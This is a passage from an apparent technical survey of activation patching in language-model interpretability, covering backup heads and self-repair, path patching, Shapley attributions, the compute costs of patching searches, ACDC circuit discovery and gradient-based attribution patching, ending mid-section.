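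Role-based groups can also show whether every step of a proposed mechanism is necessary. In *A Implies B*, the heads belong to four families. They locate the relevant rule, move that information to the end of the prompt, process the facts and decide on the first token of the proof. The researchers let the heads in the circuit run normally and gave all the others their values from the prompt with the other question. They then removed one family at a time from the circuit. In the table, 1 is the model's normal preference for the right answer, and −1 is an equally strong preference for the other one:

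| Heads that run normally | *A Implies B*: Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

In Gemma, whose circuit has 13 heads, removing the families one at a time lowers the score by 1.91, 1.34, 0.77 and 2.05. These losses add up to 6.07, but removing all four families together lowers the score by only 1.94. A chain in which every step is necessary should produce a strongly negative interaction like this one. The interaction also makes it meaningless to divide the circuit's effect into percentages for each family.

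The groups are only as reliable as the analysis that produced them, and deciding a head's role often takes judgement. L17H25 in Mistral attends mainly to the facts, but the researchers counted it as a decision head because of how it responded to other patches. L14H26 belongs to two families, depending on the token position. A role found on one task also may not carry over to another. In Gemma 2-2B, the strongest induction and retrieval heads for the token patterns were also the strongest in a task with sequences of letters, but the heads that represent the examples in abstract form largely differed between the two tasks.

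## When components compensate for or cancel one another

A head that does much of the work on a prompt can still have a small effect when patched alone, because later components react to the change. Suppose a main head adds 4 to the score. A backup head in a later layer normally adds 0, but it adds 3 when the main head is disabled. If a patched head contributes nothing, patching gives these results:

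| Heads patched | Main head adds | Backup adds | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | – |
| Main head | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Backup | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A sweep would rate the main head at 1 and the backup at 0. But the main head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the score when all later components are held fixed, is 4. Its total effect, which includes the resulting changes in later components, is 1. Pearl's terms earlier described a change of prompt, but here they describe a change to the head. An ordinary patch measures the head's total effect, which equals the prompt's indirect effect through that head.

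### The indirect object identification study

Researchers first saw this clearly in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model does the John and Mary task. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the repeated name's on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names.

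An ordinary patch doesn't show whether a head writes the answer itself or influences other heads that do. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one head (the sender) on one later point in the model (the receiver):

1. Run the model on the original and corrupted prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's corrupted activation. Freeze every other head at its original activation, but let the model recompute its MLPs and normalisation.
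3. During this run, record what the receiver would now get. The receiver can be a later head's query, key or value, or the residual stream after the last layer.
4. Run the original prompt once more, inserting only the recorded value at the receiver. Everything after it reacts as usual. Record the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every path from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits, including any effect that passes through MLPs.

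Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards, which led them to 26 heads with seven roles:

| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to the correct name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to a name and lower its score |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
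| Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Signal that a name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Send the same signal by another route |
| Previous token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Supply the induction heads with information about the preceding token |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Gain influence when the name movers are disabled |

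To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers passed representations of names through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the figure for the negative heads was 98%.

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the position of the repeated name's first occurrence and one for the name's identity. Patching in a reversed position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and patching in a reversed identity signal lowered it to 1.77. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, close to the −2.77 expected if the two effects were additive.

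### What happened when the name movers were disabled

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages over the corrupted prompts, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching with these outputs still replaced, and other heads had the largest direct effects. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers", using a 2% cutoff that they call arbitrary.

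Four of the eight heads closely resemble the name movers. Of the others, L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names, L11H2 attends more to the repeated name's first occurrence, and L9H7 attends to its second occurrence and pushes the output away from that name. The negative heads also contributed to the recovery by suppressing the correct name less, and one of them, L10H7, began to promote it.

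*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains the change in the negative heads. These heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to, and the name movers' output draws their attention to the correct name. When the researchers replaced the name movers' output in the negative heads' input with activations from prompts with unrelated names, the gap in attention between the two names shrank to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. The heads then suppressed both names about equally, which hardly affects the logit difference.

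### How much later components restore

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They named the effect after the Hydra, a mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

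In one study, researchers ablated one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. They then measured how every later layer's direct effect on the top token's logit changed. For ablations in the middle layers, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. When attention layer 18 was ablated, layer 20 contributed much more, and later MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. Attention supplied more of the response to earlier ablations, while MLPs supplied nearly all of it when layer 23 of 32 was ablated. For layer 23, a linear fit to the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it restored.

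*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If disabling a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, across several model families. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct effect that was removed. No fixed factor can therefore convert a patching effect into a direct effect.

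Part of this repair comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, a model divides the final residual vector by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. If a patch changes the factor to $S'$ and no other component reacts, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model tends to shorten the vector, which makes $S'$ smaller and scales up everything that remains. With a logit of 15, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the loss disappears even though no head or MLP has done anything differently.

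Averaged across many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. They also traced repair to small sets of MLP neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons were responsible on different prompts, so it is hard to list a head's backups in advance.

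Further training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of L9H9 grew steadily during fine-tuning on the name task, until its behaviour shifted abruptly.

### Measurements in larger and newer models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair on the name task into its sources. They disabled the heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models, removing a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits in each. Four of the models show how much the response varied:

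| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Restored by suppressing heads | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Restored by other heads | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Restored by MLPs | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Restored by normalisation | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Loss that remained | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

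In the two smaller models the damage slightly improved the answer, while in Pythia-12B about two thirds of the damage reached the output. Patching these heads would therefore make them look useless in the smaller models and important in Pythia-12B, although their direct contributions were similar. The repair also differed between the two smaller models, with suppressive heads doing most of it in Pythia-410M and other heads doing all of it in Pythia-1B.

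Gupta and colleagues also found repair in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. When they disabled ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from other heads and MLPs and 0.32 from the suppressing heads. Repair also occurs when heads are degraded rather than removed. When they stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at only 4-bit precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

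### Do backups switch on, or stop holding back?

The word "backup" suggests a component that waits until another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already active and oppose the main component all along. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral value ($\lambda = 0$) to their activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value ($\lambda = -1$). At each step, they measured the contribution $E$ of later neurons and other small units. It was close to a straight line:

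$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at the neutral value. A negative slope $\gamma$ means the unit counteracts the main neurons' signal. Of 81 later units, 52 had a clearly negative slope and 16 had a clearly positive one. The backup in the toy case could follow the line $3 - 3\lambda$, which gives 0 in the intact model and 3 once the main head's signal is gone. It would seem to switch on, even though its response to the main head had not changed.

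In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested in layers 10 and 11 fitted such a line, all with negative slopes. The negative head L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by the backup head L11H2, at −0.13. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes in the four larger models. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping in the activation from an opposite statement may not shorten the residual vector the way removing a head does.

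The evidence for a standing opposition is good, but it doesn't establish that all self-repair works this way. The researchers tested the larger models on only one task, and they had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Gupta and colleagues found that completely disabling Pythia's retrieval heads made the backup heads respond, but removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads produced hardly any response. Some of the response must therefore depend on wider changes in the model.

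### Direct effect or total effect

McGrath and colleagues distinguish compensation by a backup from erasure, where a later component partly cancels what an earlier one writes. A modified toy case shows the difference. The main head adds 4 in both columns, but the second component is the backup in one and an eraser in the other. The eraser subtracts 3 when the main head is active and does nothing otherwise.

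| Intervention | Score with a backup | Score with an eraser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Disable the main head | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Disable the main head, freeze the second component | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Disable the second component | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Disable both | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The main head has a direct effect of 4 and a total effect of 1 in both models. In the model with a backup, the head supplied the entire intact score of 4, so the total effect understates its role. In the model with an eraser, the intact score was only 1, so the direct effect includes a contribution that never reached the output. Disabling the second component distinguishes the two cases, because the score stays the same if that component is a backup and rises by 3 if it is an eraser.

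Rushing and Nanda ask but don't settle whether a head with a high direct effect and perfect repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether the original layer or the parts that take over are responsible. They suggest that theories of actual causality, which are attempts to define what caused a particular event, may help.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the question is specific. The total effect predicts what happens if someone removes or edits the head, so it is the right number for pruning a model. The direct effect measures how much the head's own output contributed to this answer, given what every other component did. It captures almost none of the influence of heads that work through others, such as the S-inhibition heads, which matter because they change where the name movers attend. A researcher who wants to know why the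 model chose "Mary" needs both numbers, and a large gap between them is a reason to look at the later components.

Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that self-repair will mislead researchers about which heads belong in a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when repair hides much of their effect. Borderline heads are easier to misjudge, especially if some are repaired more than others.

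### Heads that pull in opposite directions

Because a group patch measures only a net effect, heads with opposite signs can hide one another.

Wang and colleagues' results show that an incomplete explanation can look accurate when components compensate for or cancel one another. Their 26-head circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's, while a simpler circuit without any negative or backup heads came within 0.1. But when they removed the same heads from the simpler circuit and the full model, the full model did much better because it still had its backup heads. The 26-head circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for all the heads in a given role, but a greedy search found sets whose removal made it differ from the full model by up to 3.09 logits.

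Heads' responses to damage can also cancel one another. In Pythia-12B, other heads together restored only 0.07 logits, but when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the responding heads at their normal outputs, the loss grew by 0.30. The 0.07 may therefore be the net result of larger helpful and harmful responses, although the 0.30 also includes knock-on effects in later layers.

Heads that favour the wrong answer can outweigh those that favour the right one. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied a stage early in training when Pythia models prefer the repeated name. In Pythia-160M, the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's averaged −0.75. This difference rose by 0.80 when they replaced the outputs of 21 heads that favoured the repeated name with averages from prompts without a repeated name. The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model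 had almost no direct effect at this stage.

Effects can also cancel across prompts. If a patch raises the score by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages the absolute change on each prompt to test an explanation, but keeps the sign to find what drove a single output.

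### Freezing, joint patches and Shapley values

Freezing later components stops them from compensating. Path patching does this for heads, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths through a model. Rushing and Nanda also recommend freezing the normalisation factor and not replacing activations with zeros, because zeros change the length of the residual vector most. But freezing puts the model in a state that no prompt would produce, because later heads still respond to a signal that has been removed. As the eraser shows, freezing can also attribute to a head an effect that the intact model cancels.

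The alternative is to patch suspected backups together with the main head, which reveals the full loss of 4 in the toy case. It is hard to know which heads to include, because a backup may show no effect until the main head is disabled. Wang and colleagues found backups by disabling the main heads and repeating the search. That second search can miss backups that act only once the first ones are also disabled. Patching a large enough group of heads will also damage the model, whatever those heads normally do.

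Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid choosing one group. Disable the heads one after another in some order and record how much each adds to the loss at its turn. A head's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. For $m$ heads,

$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\left[L(P_h^{\pi} \cup \{h\}) - L(P_h^{\pi})\right]$$

where $L$ is the loss from disabling a group and $P_h^{\pi}$ contains the heads that come before $h$ in order $\pi$. The toy case has two orders:

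| Order | Main head's share | Backup's share |
|---|---|---|
| Main head, then backup | 1 | 3 |
| Backup, then main head | 4 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The values add up to the joint loss of 4, whereas the single-patch effects add up to 1. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves more generally that scores from leaving out one item at a time can't be Shapley values, except in a degenerate case.

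Even GPT-2 small has too many possible groups of heads for researchers to compute exact values, so they would have to estimate them by sampling random orders of the heads. Some work applies the formula to heads without patching them. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses measurements of heads as inputs to a separate classifier. The resulting values show which heads help the classifier predict, but not which heads caused the model's answer.

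Shapley values also measure something different from both the direct and the total effect. The backup gets 1.5 although it contributed nothing to the intact model's answer, because the average includes orders in which the main head is removed first. L10H7 normally opposes the correct name but supports it once the name movers are disabled, so its average would mix both roles and could be near zero.

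## The cost of exact and repeated patching

Exact patching requires running the model again for every component tested. One run of a small model takes a fraction of a second, but searching for backup components or interactions, or computing Shapley values, may require thousands or millions of runs.

### Counting the runs

A sweep of $N$ components over $P$ prompt pairs takes $N \times P$ patched runs, plus two unpatched runs per pair. For example, Gandikota and colleagues ran three sweeps of 1,152 heads over 200 pairs, and each sweep took 230,400 patched runs. Patching each of $T$ token positions separately multiplies the number of patched runs by $T$.

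Greedy selection needs $N$ runs per pair to find the first head, $N-1$ to find the best head to add to it, and so on. Choosing $k$ heads therefore takes

$$N + (N-1) + \dots + (N-k+1) = kN - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

runs. These are the numbers of patched runs per prompt pair for two models:

| Experiment | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| One sweep | 144 | 1,024 |
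| One sweep at each of 20 positions | 2,880 | 20,480 |
| Greedy selection of ten heads | 1,395 | 10,195 |
| All pairs | 10,296 | 523,776 |
| All groups of three | 487,344 | 178,433,024 |
| All subsets | about $2 \times 10^{43}$ | about $2 \times 10^{308}$ |

Even a single sweep takes a lot of compute when the components are small. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count every neuron at every token position as a separate component, so Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

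Patching a layer doesn't change any activations before it, so a program can store the residual stream there and compute only the later layers. This roughly halves the computation for a sweep over the whole model. The program can also process several patched copies of a prompt in one batch, but neither method changes how fast the number of runs grows.

### Measured times and budgets

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, timed patching on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. To find which heads carry information from written-out reasoning to the final answer of a maths problem, they took each token of the reasoning and copied each head's output, one head at a time, into a run without reasoning, at the position just after "The answer is". Patching all 336 heads for one token took 29.58 seconds on a single RTX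 6000 Ada graphics card, or about 11 runs per second. At that speed, 100 tokens of reasoning take 49 minutes.

At the same speed, testing all pairs of heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 13 hours per prompt pair, and sweeping Chinchilla's neurons would take seven and a half years. The real times would be much longer, because both models are far larger than Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Patching single heads hardly moved the model towards its behaviour with reasoning, so Dura and colleagues patched the top three heads for each part of speech (nouns, verbs and so on) as one group. They used only 32 problems and didn't have the computing power to test whether using more or fewer than three heads per part of speech would have changed the results.

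Using fewer or shorter prompts also reduces the compute needed for patching. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used exact patching to decide which heads of Qwen3-1.7B should keep ordinary attention when a more efficient mechanism replaces the rest. It used eight prompt pairs for each of five retrieval tasks, with about 4,000 tokens per prompt. A full sweep of the model's 448 heads over these 40 pairs would take 17,920 runs. More pairs would probably have added little, since a ranking from six samples already had a correlation of 0.92 with one from 32. Short prompts also gave largely the same top heads as long ones, although the exact ranks shifted. Tan and colleagues consider full patching manageable at this size but increasingly demanding for the largest models. It still takes much less compute than training a separate model for every candidate choice of heads.

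### Screening layers before heads

Tan and colleagues reduced the number of runs by searching in two stages:

1. Patch all the heads in a layer together, one layer at a time.
2. Discard the layers with small effects, then patch each head in the remaining layers separately.

Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers of 16 heads. If ten layers pass the first stage, the search takes 28 + 10 × 16 = 188 runs per pair, instead of the 448 needed to patch every head individually. If all 28 pass, it takes 476, which is more than skipping the first stage. Screening saves the most runs when the important heads are in a few layers. In this model, the 29 heads that mattered most for retrieval were mainly in the later layers, but many of those layers also contained heads that did almost nothing.

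The more serious problem is that effects within a layer can cancel out. Suppose that two layers have four heads each:

| Layer | Effects of its heads | Joint effect | Result of screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, −3, 0, 0 | 0 | Discarded |
| B | +1, 0, 0, 0 | +1 | Kept |

The screen discards the two strongest heads and keeps a much weaker one. A lower cutoff doesn't help, because layer A's joint effect is exactly zero. Real layers, such as layer 10 of GPT-2 small, also contain heads with opposite effects.

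When two heads in a layer are redundant, the layer can pass a noising screen because patching it disables both heads, but neither head shows an effect when patched alone in the second stage. The layer result is then more informative, and the researcher should test pairs of heads within the layer.

### Blocks and hierarchical splitting

The groups can be random sets of components instead of layers. In Kramár and colleagues' Blocks method, a program shuffles the components and divides them into blocks of equal size. It patches each block as a whole, then goes through the blocks from largest effect to smallest, patching their members one by one until the budget runs out.

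With $N$ components in blocks of size $B$, the first stage takes $N/B$ runs, and patching the components of $m$ blocks individually takes another $mB$. The total is smallest when $B = \sqrt{N/m}$. Suppose that 4 of 1,024 heads have an effect, all in different blocks. Blocks of 16 then need 64 + 64 = 128 runs. Blocks of 4 need 256 + 16 = 272 because there are more blocks to patch, and blocks of 64 need 16 + 256 = 272 because each block contains more heads to patch individually.

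Hierarchical splitting avoids having to choose a single block size. The program patches a few large blocks, then repeatedly takes the block with the largest effect that it hasn't yet split, divides it into smaller blocks, and patches those. If only one of 1,024 heads has an effect, splitting in half each time finds it in 20 runs, two at each of ten levels. If four heads have an effect, finding them all takes at most 70 runs.

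These figures assume that all the other heads have no effect. In practice, the many small effects in a large block can add up and hide an important head or make an unimportant block look promising. Cancellation is also more likely in large blocks. Two particular heads have about an even chance of landing in the same half of the model, but only a 1.5% chance of sharing a block of 16. With small blocks, reshuffling the heads and repeating the search will therefore usually separate a +3 head from a −3 head. This isn't possible when the groups are layers.

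### Inferring single effects from random subsets

Kramár and colleagues also describe a method in which every run provides information about every component. They call it subsampling:

1. Choose a prompt pair at random.
2. Include each component in the patch with some probability $p$, independently of the others.
3. Patch all the chosen components together and record the effect.
4. Repeat many times. For each component, subtract the average effect of the patches without it from the average effect of those with it.

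If the components' effects are additive, the other components contribute equally to both averages in expectation, so the difference between the averages estimates the component's own effect. This method can find both heads in layer A because some patches include only one of them.

Interactions bias the estimate. If $I(n)$ is the single effect of component $n$ and $\sigma_{nj}$ its interaction with component $j$, and there are no interactions among three or more components, Kramár and colleagues show that the expected estimate is

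$$I(n) + p \sum_{j \ne n} \sigma_{nj}$$

A smaller $p$ therefore brings the estimate closer to the result of an ordinary single patch. But the bias can be informative. In the earlier example of a main head and its backup, the loss was 1 for the main head alone, 0 for the backup alone, and 4 for both together, so the interaction is 3. With $p = 0.5$, the expected estimates are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for the main head and 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 for the backup, which are exactly their Shapley values. The expected estimates at $p = 0.5$ equal the Shapley values whenever all the interactions are between pairs.

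Subsampling may not reduce the number of runs needed for a single prompt pair. If effects add up, the standard error of each estimate is roughly the square root of the sum of all squared effects divided by the number of runs. With ten heads that each have an effect of 1, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 1,000 runs, almost as many as an exact sweep of 1,024 heads. Subsampling is more useful with many prompt pairs, because each run can use a different one. An exact sweep over 100 pairs takes 102,400 runs, while about 1,000 random patches can give a usable average if the effects don't vary too much between prompts. Blocks and hierarchical splitting have to start again for every pair. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend Blocks for a single pair and subsampling for many.

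Another method for many prompt pairs doesn't assume that effects are additive. It patches every head on one new pair, ranks the heads by their average effect so far, measures the top few on all remaining pairs, and repeats. With 1,024 heads and 64 pairs, fully measuring 16 heads per round splits the runs about equally between testing every head on the new pair and measuring the top heads on the rest. The first round takes about 2,000 runs and gives complete results for the 16 most promising heads, whereas a full sweep takes 65,536 runs. The method can miss heads that matter on only a few prompts.

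Kramár and colleagues found that these shortcuts beat patching components one by one in random order, although gradient estimates did better still. None of these methods is guaranteed to find every important head, but patching the top candidates individually removes false positives.

### Removing connections one at a time

Finding a circuit also means finding which components feed into which others, and there are far more connections than components. In GPT-2 small, a head's query, key and value can each receive input from the token embeddings and from every head and MLP in earlier layers. This gives 31,320 connections across all heads, and connections into the MLPs and the output add about 1,200 more.

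Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output:

1. Take a component and one of the connections into it. Replace what passes through that connection with its value from the corrupted run. Connections removed earlier stay corrupted.
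2. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model's output.
3. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue with the next connection until all have had a turn.

On the task of completing a war's dates with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

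ACDC tests each connection only once, in the context of whatever has already gone. If it instead looked for the least important remaining connection at every step, it could need about 500 million tests. The price of this shortcut is that the order matters. Suppose that connections A and B are redundant:

| Order | First test | Second test | Circuit contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Removing A changes nothing | Removing B ruins the answer | B |
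| B, then A | Removing B changes nothing | Removing A ruins the answer | A |

Both circuits work, but neither shows that the model has two routes. Conmy and colleagues went through the model from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered to lower-numbered heads. In one of their experiments, using a different order changed the results.

The threshold can matter just as much. Suppose that removing each of 20 connections increases the divergence by 0.009, regardless of which others have been removed. ACDC removes all 20 when $\tau = 0.01$, for a total increase of 0.18, but keeps them all when $\tau = 0.008$. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total, so researchers still have to check how well the final circuit works.

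The choice of score and replacement values also affected which circuits ACDC found. When Conmy and colleagues scored the John and Mary task by logit difference, ACDC missed the heads that suppress the correct name, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the exact circuits at any positive threshold when it replaced them with zeros. For the larger models, the hand-made circuits used for comparison may themselves contain unnecessary connections and lack important ones.

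ACDC is also slow. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt, reports that ACDC took about five hours to find one in GPT-2 Large on an A100 graphics card. Gradient methods took less than ten seconds, so the paper leaves ACDC out of its main experiments.

### Pruning before patching

Path patching is expensive for a similar reason, because it tests many possible senders for every receiver. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, first remove heads that are unlikely to matter. They adapted a pruning method called FLAP, which normally combines the size of a head's weights with statistics of its activations. Their version uses the difference between the head's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts:

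$$\text{score} = |W| \times \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupted}} \rVert$$

This takes only a few runs, and it suits patching because replacing an activation with an identical one can't have any effect. But a head's activations can differ greatly between the prompts without influencing the answer.

Andersen and colleagues kept every head that either the original or the adapted method selected, then ran path patching on those heads alone. This reduced the number of heads to search by 56% on average and the computation needed for path patching by 60–93%, making it roughly 2.5 to 15 times as fast. The saving can exceed 56% because path patching then has fewer senders and fewer receivers to test.

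If pruning removes a head that matters, path patching can't find it. In GPT-2 small, the adapted pruning method alone removed 68% of all heads but kept an average of 86% of those that ordinary path patching had found. The original method kept about as many of those heads but removed only 45% of all heads. Pruning can't replace patching, because it scores heads separately and leaves circuits that are too large. On a task about gendered pronouns, the original method needed 87 heads and the adapted one 38 to match the performance of the path-patching circuit.

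Other recent methods search below the level of heads. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads and single neurons in one joint optimisation, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a level in advance. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, lets researchers choose between one score for each head or MLP layer and separate scores for each neuron and each entry of a head's output. The finer scores are useful for pruning or fine-tuning those small parts directly, but an exact sweep of GPT-2 small at that level takes 46,080 runs per prompt pair, compared with 156 at the coarser level.

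## Estimating all patches at once with gradients

An exact sweep needs a separate run for each component because the later layers respond differently to each patch. Attribution patching estimates all these responses at once by treating the model as linear around the recipient run. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

### The derivation

Let $F(a)$ be the score when one component has activation $a$ in the recipient run and everything after it reacts as usual. The component's activation is $a^R$ in the recipient run and $a^D$ in the donor run, and $\delta = a^D - a^R$. A Taylor expansion writes the exact effect of the patch as a series:

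$$F(a^D) - F(a^R) = \delta \cdot \nabla F(a^R) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ says how fast the score changes with each entry of the activation. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives, which say how fast the gradient itself changes. If the score changes almost linearly between the two activations, the first term is enough:

$$\hat{E} = (a^D - a^R) \cdot \nabla F(a^R)$$

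Suppose a head's output has two entries, which differ by 0.5 and −1 between the runs, and the gradient is 2 for the first entry and 0.4 for the second. The estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0.4 = 0.6.

The method is fast because one backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model. The pass starts at the score and works back through the layers, as in training. The whole procedure has four steps:

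1. Run the model on the donor prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the recipient prompt, store its activations and compute the score.
3. Run the backward pass from that score and store the gradient for each activation.
4. For each component, multiply the activation difference by the gradient, entry by entry, and add up the products.

*Attribution Patching* describes this method, which Nanda worked on at Anthropic, and estimates how much compute it saves for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Patching each of the 1,200 heads at each position would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four, or 30,000 times fewer. Nanda admits the comparison is a little unfair, since a cleverer search would need fewer exact patches.

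The same backward pass gives estimates for attention weights, values, queries and keys. In the earlier example of a head with two source tokens, the clean weights differ from the corrupted ones by 0.7 and −0.7, and the corrupted values are 1.5 and −2. Each unit of weight on a token adds that token's value to the head's output, so the estimated gain is 0.7 × 1.5 + (−0.7) × (−2) = 2.45, the same as the gain from patching the pattern. With the values fixed, a head's output is linear in its weights, so any error in the estimate arises after the head. Estimates are less reliable for queries and keys because their effects also pass through the nonlinear softmax.

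### Where the linear estimate works

Nanda compared estimated and exact effects for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values, attention patterns and most layer outputs. They were poor for the first MLP layer and for patches of the whole residual stream.

The results are poor partly because the score can curve further from the gradient's linear estimate when a patch is large, and partly because of normalisation. Before each layer, the model rescales the residual vector to a fixed size, so changing only the vector's length doesn't affect the layer's input. The gradient is therefore zero along the current residual vector, and the estimate omits the part of the patch that points in that direction. This hardly matters for one head's small contribution, but it matters a great deal when the patch replaces the entire vector. Nanda had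 expected patches of the residual stream near the last layer to be almost perfectly linear, but found that normalisation ruined the estimates there too. Treating the scaling factor as a constant may help, unless the model uses normalisation as part of its computation.

Estimates can also differ from exact effects for heads that have backups. The backups respond in a strongly non-linear way, so a gradient at the starting point usually doesn't capture how they cancel the change. Attribution patching may therefore flag a head that has little effect when patched exactly. Nanda considers this partly an advantage, although the size and even the sign of such an estimate can be wrong.

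### From components to connections

A small change to the formula gives the effect of one connection. For a sender $u$ and a later receiver $v$, it multiplies the difference in the sender's output by the gradient with respect to the receiver's input:

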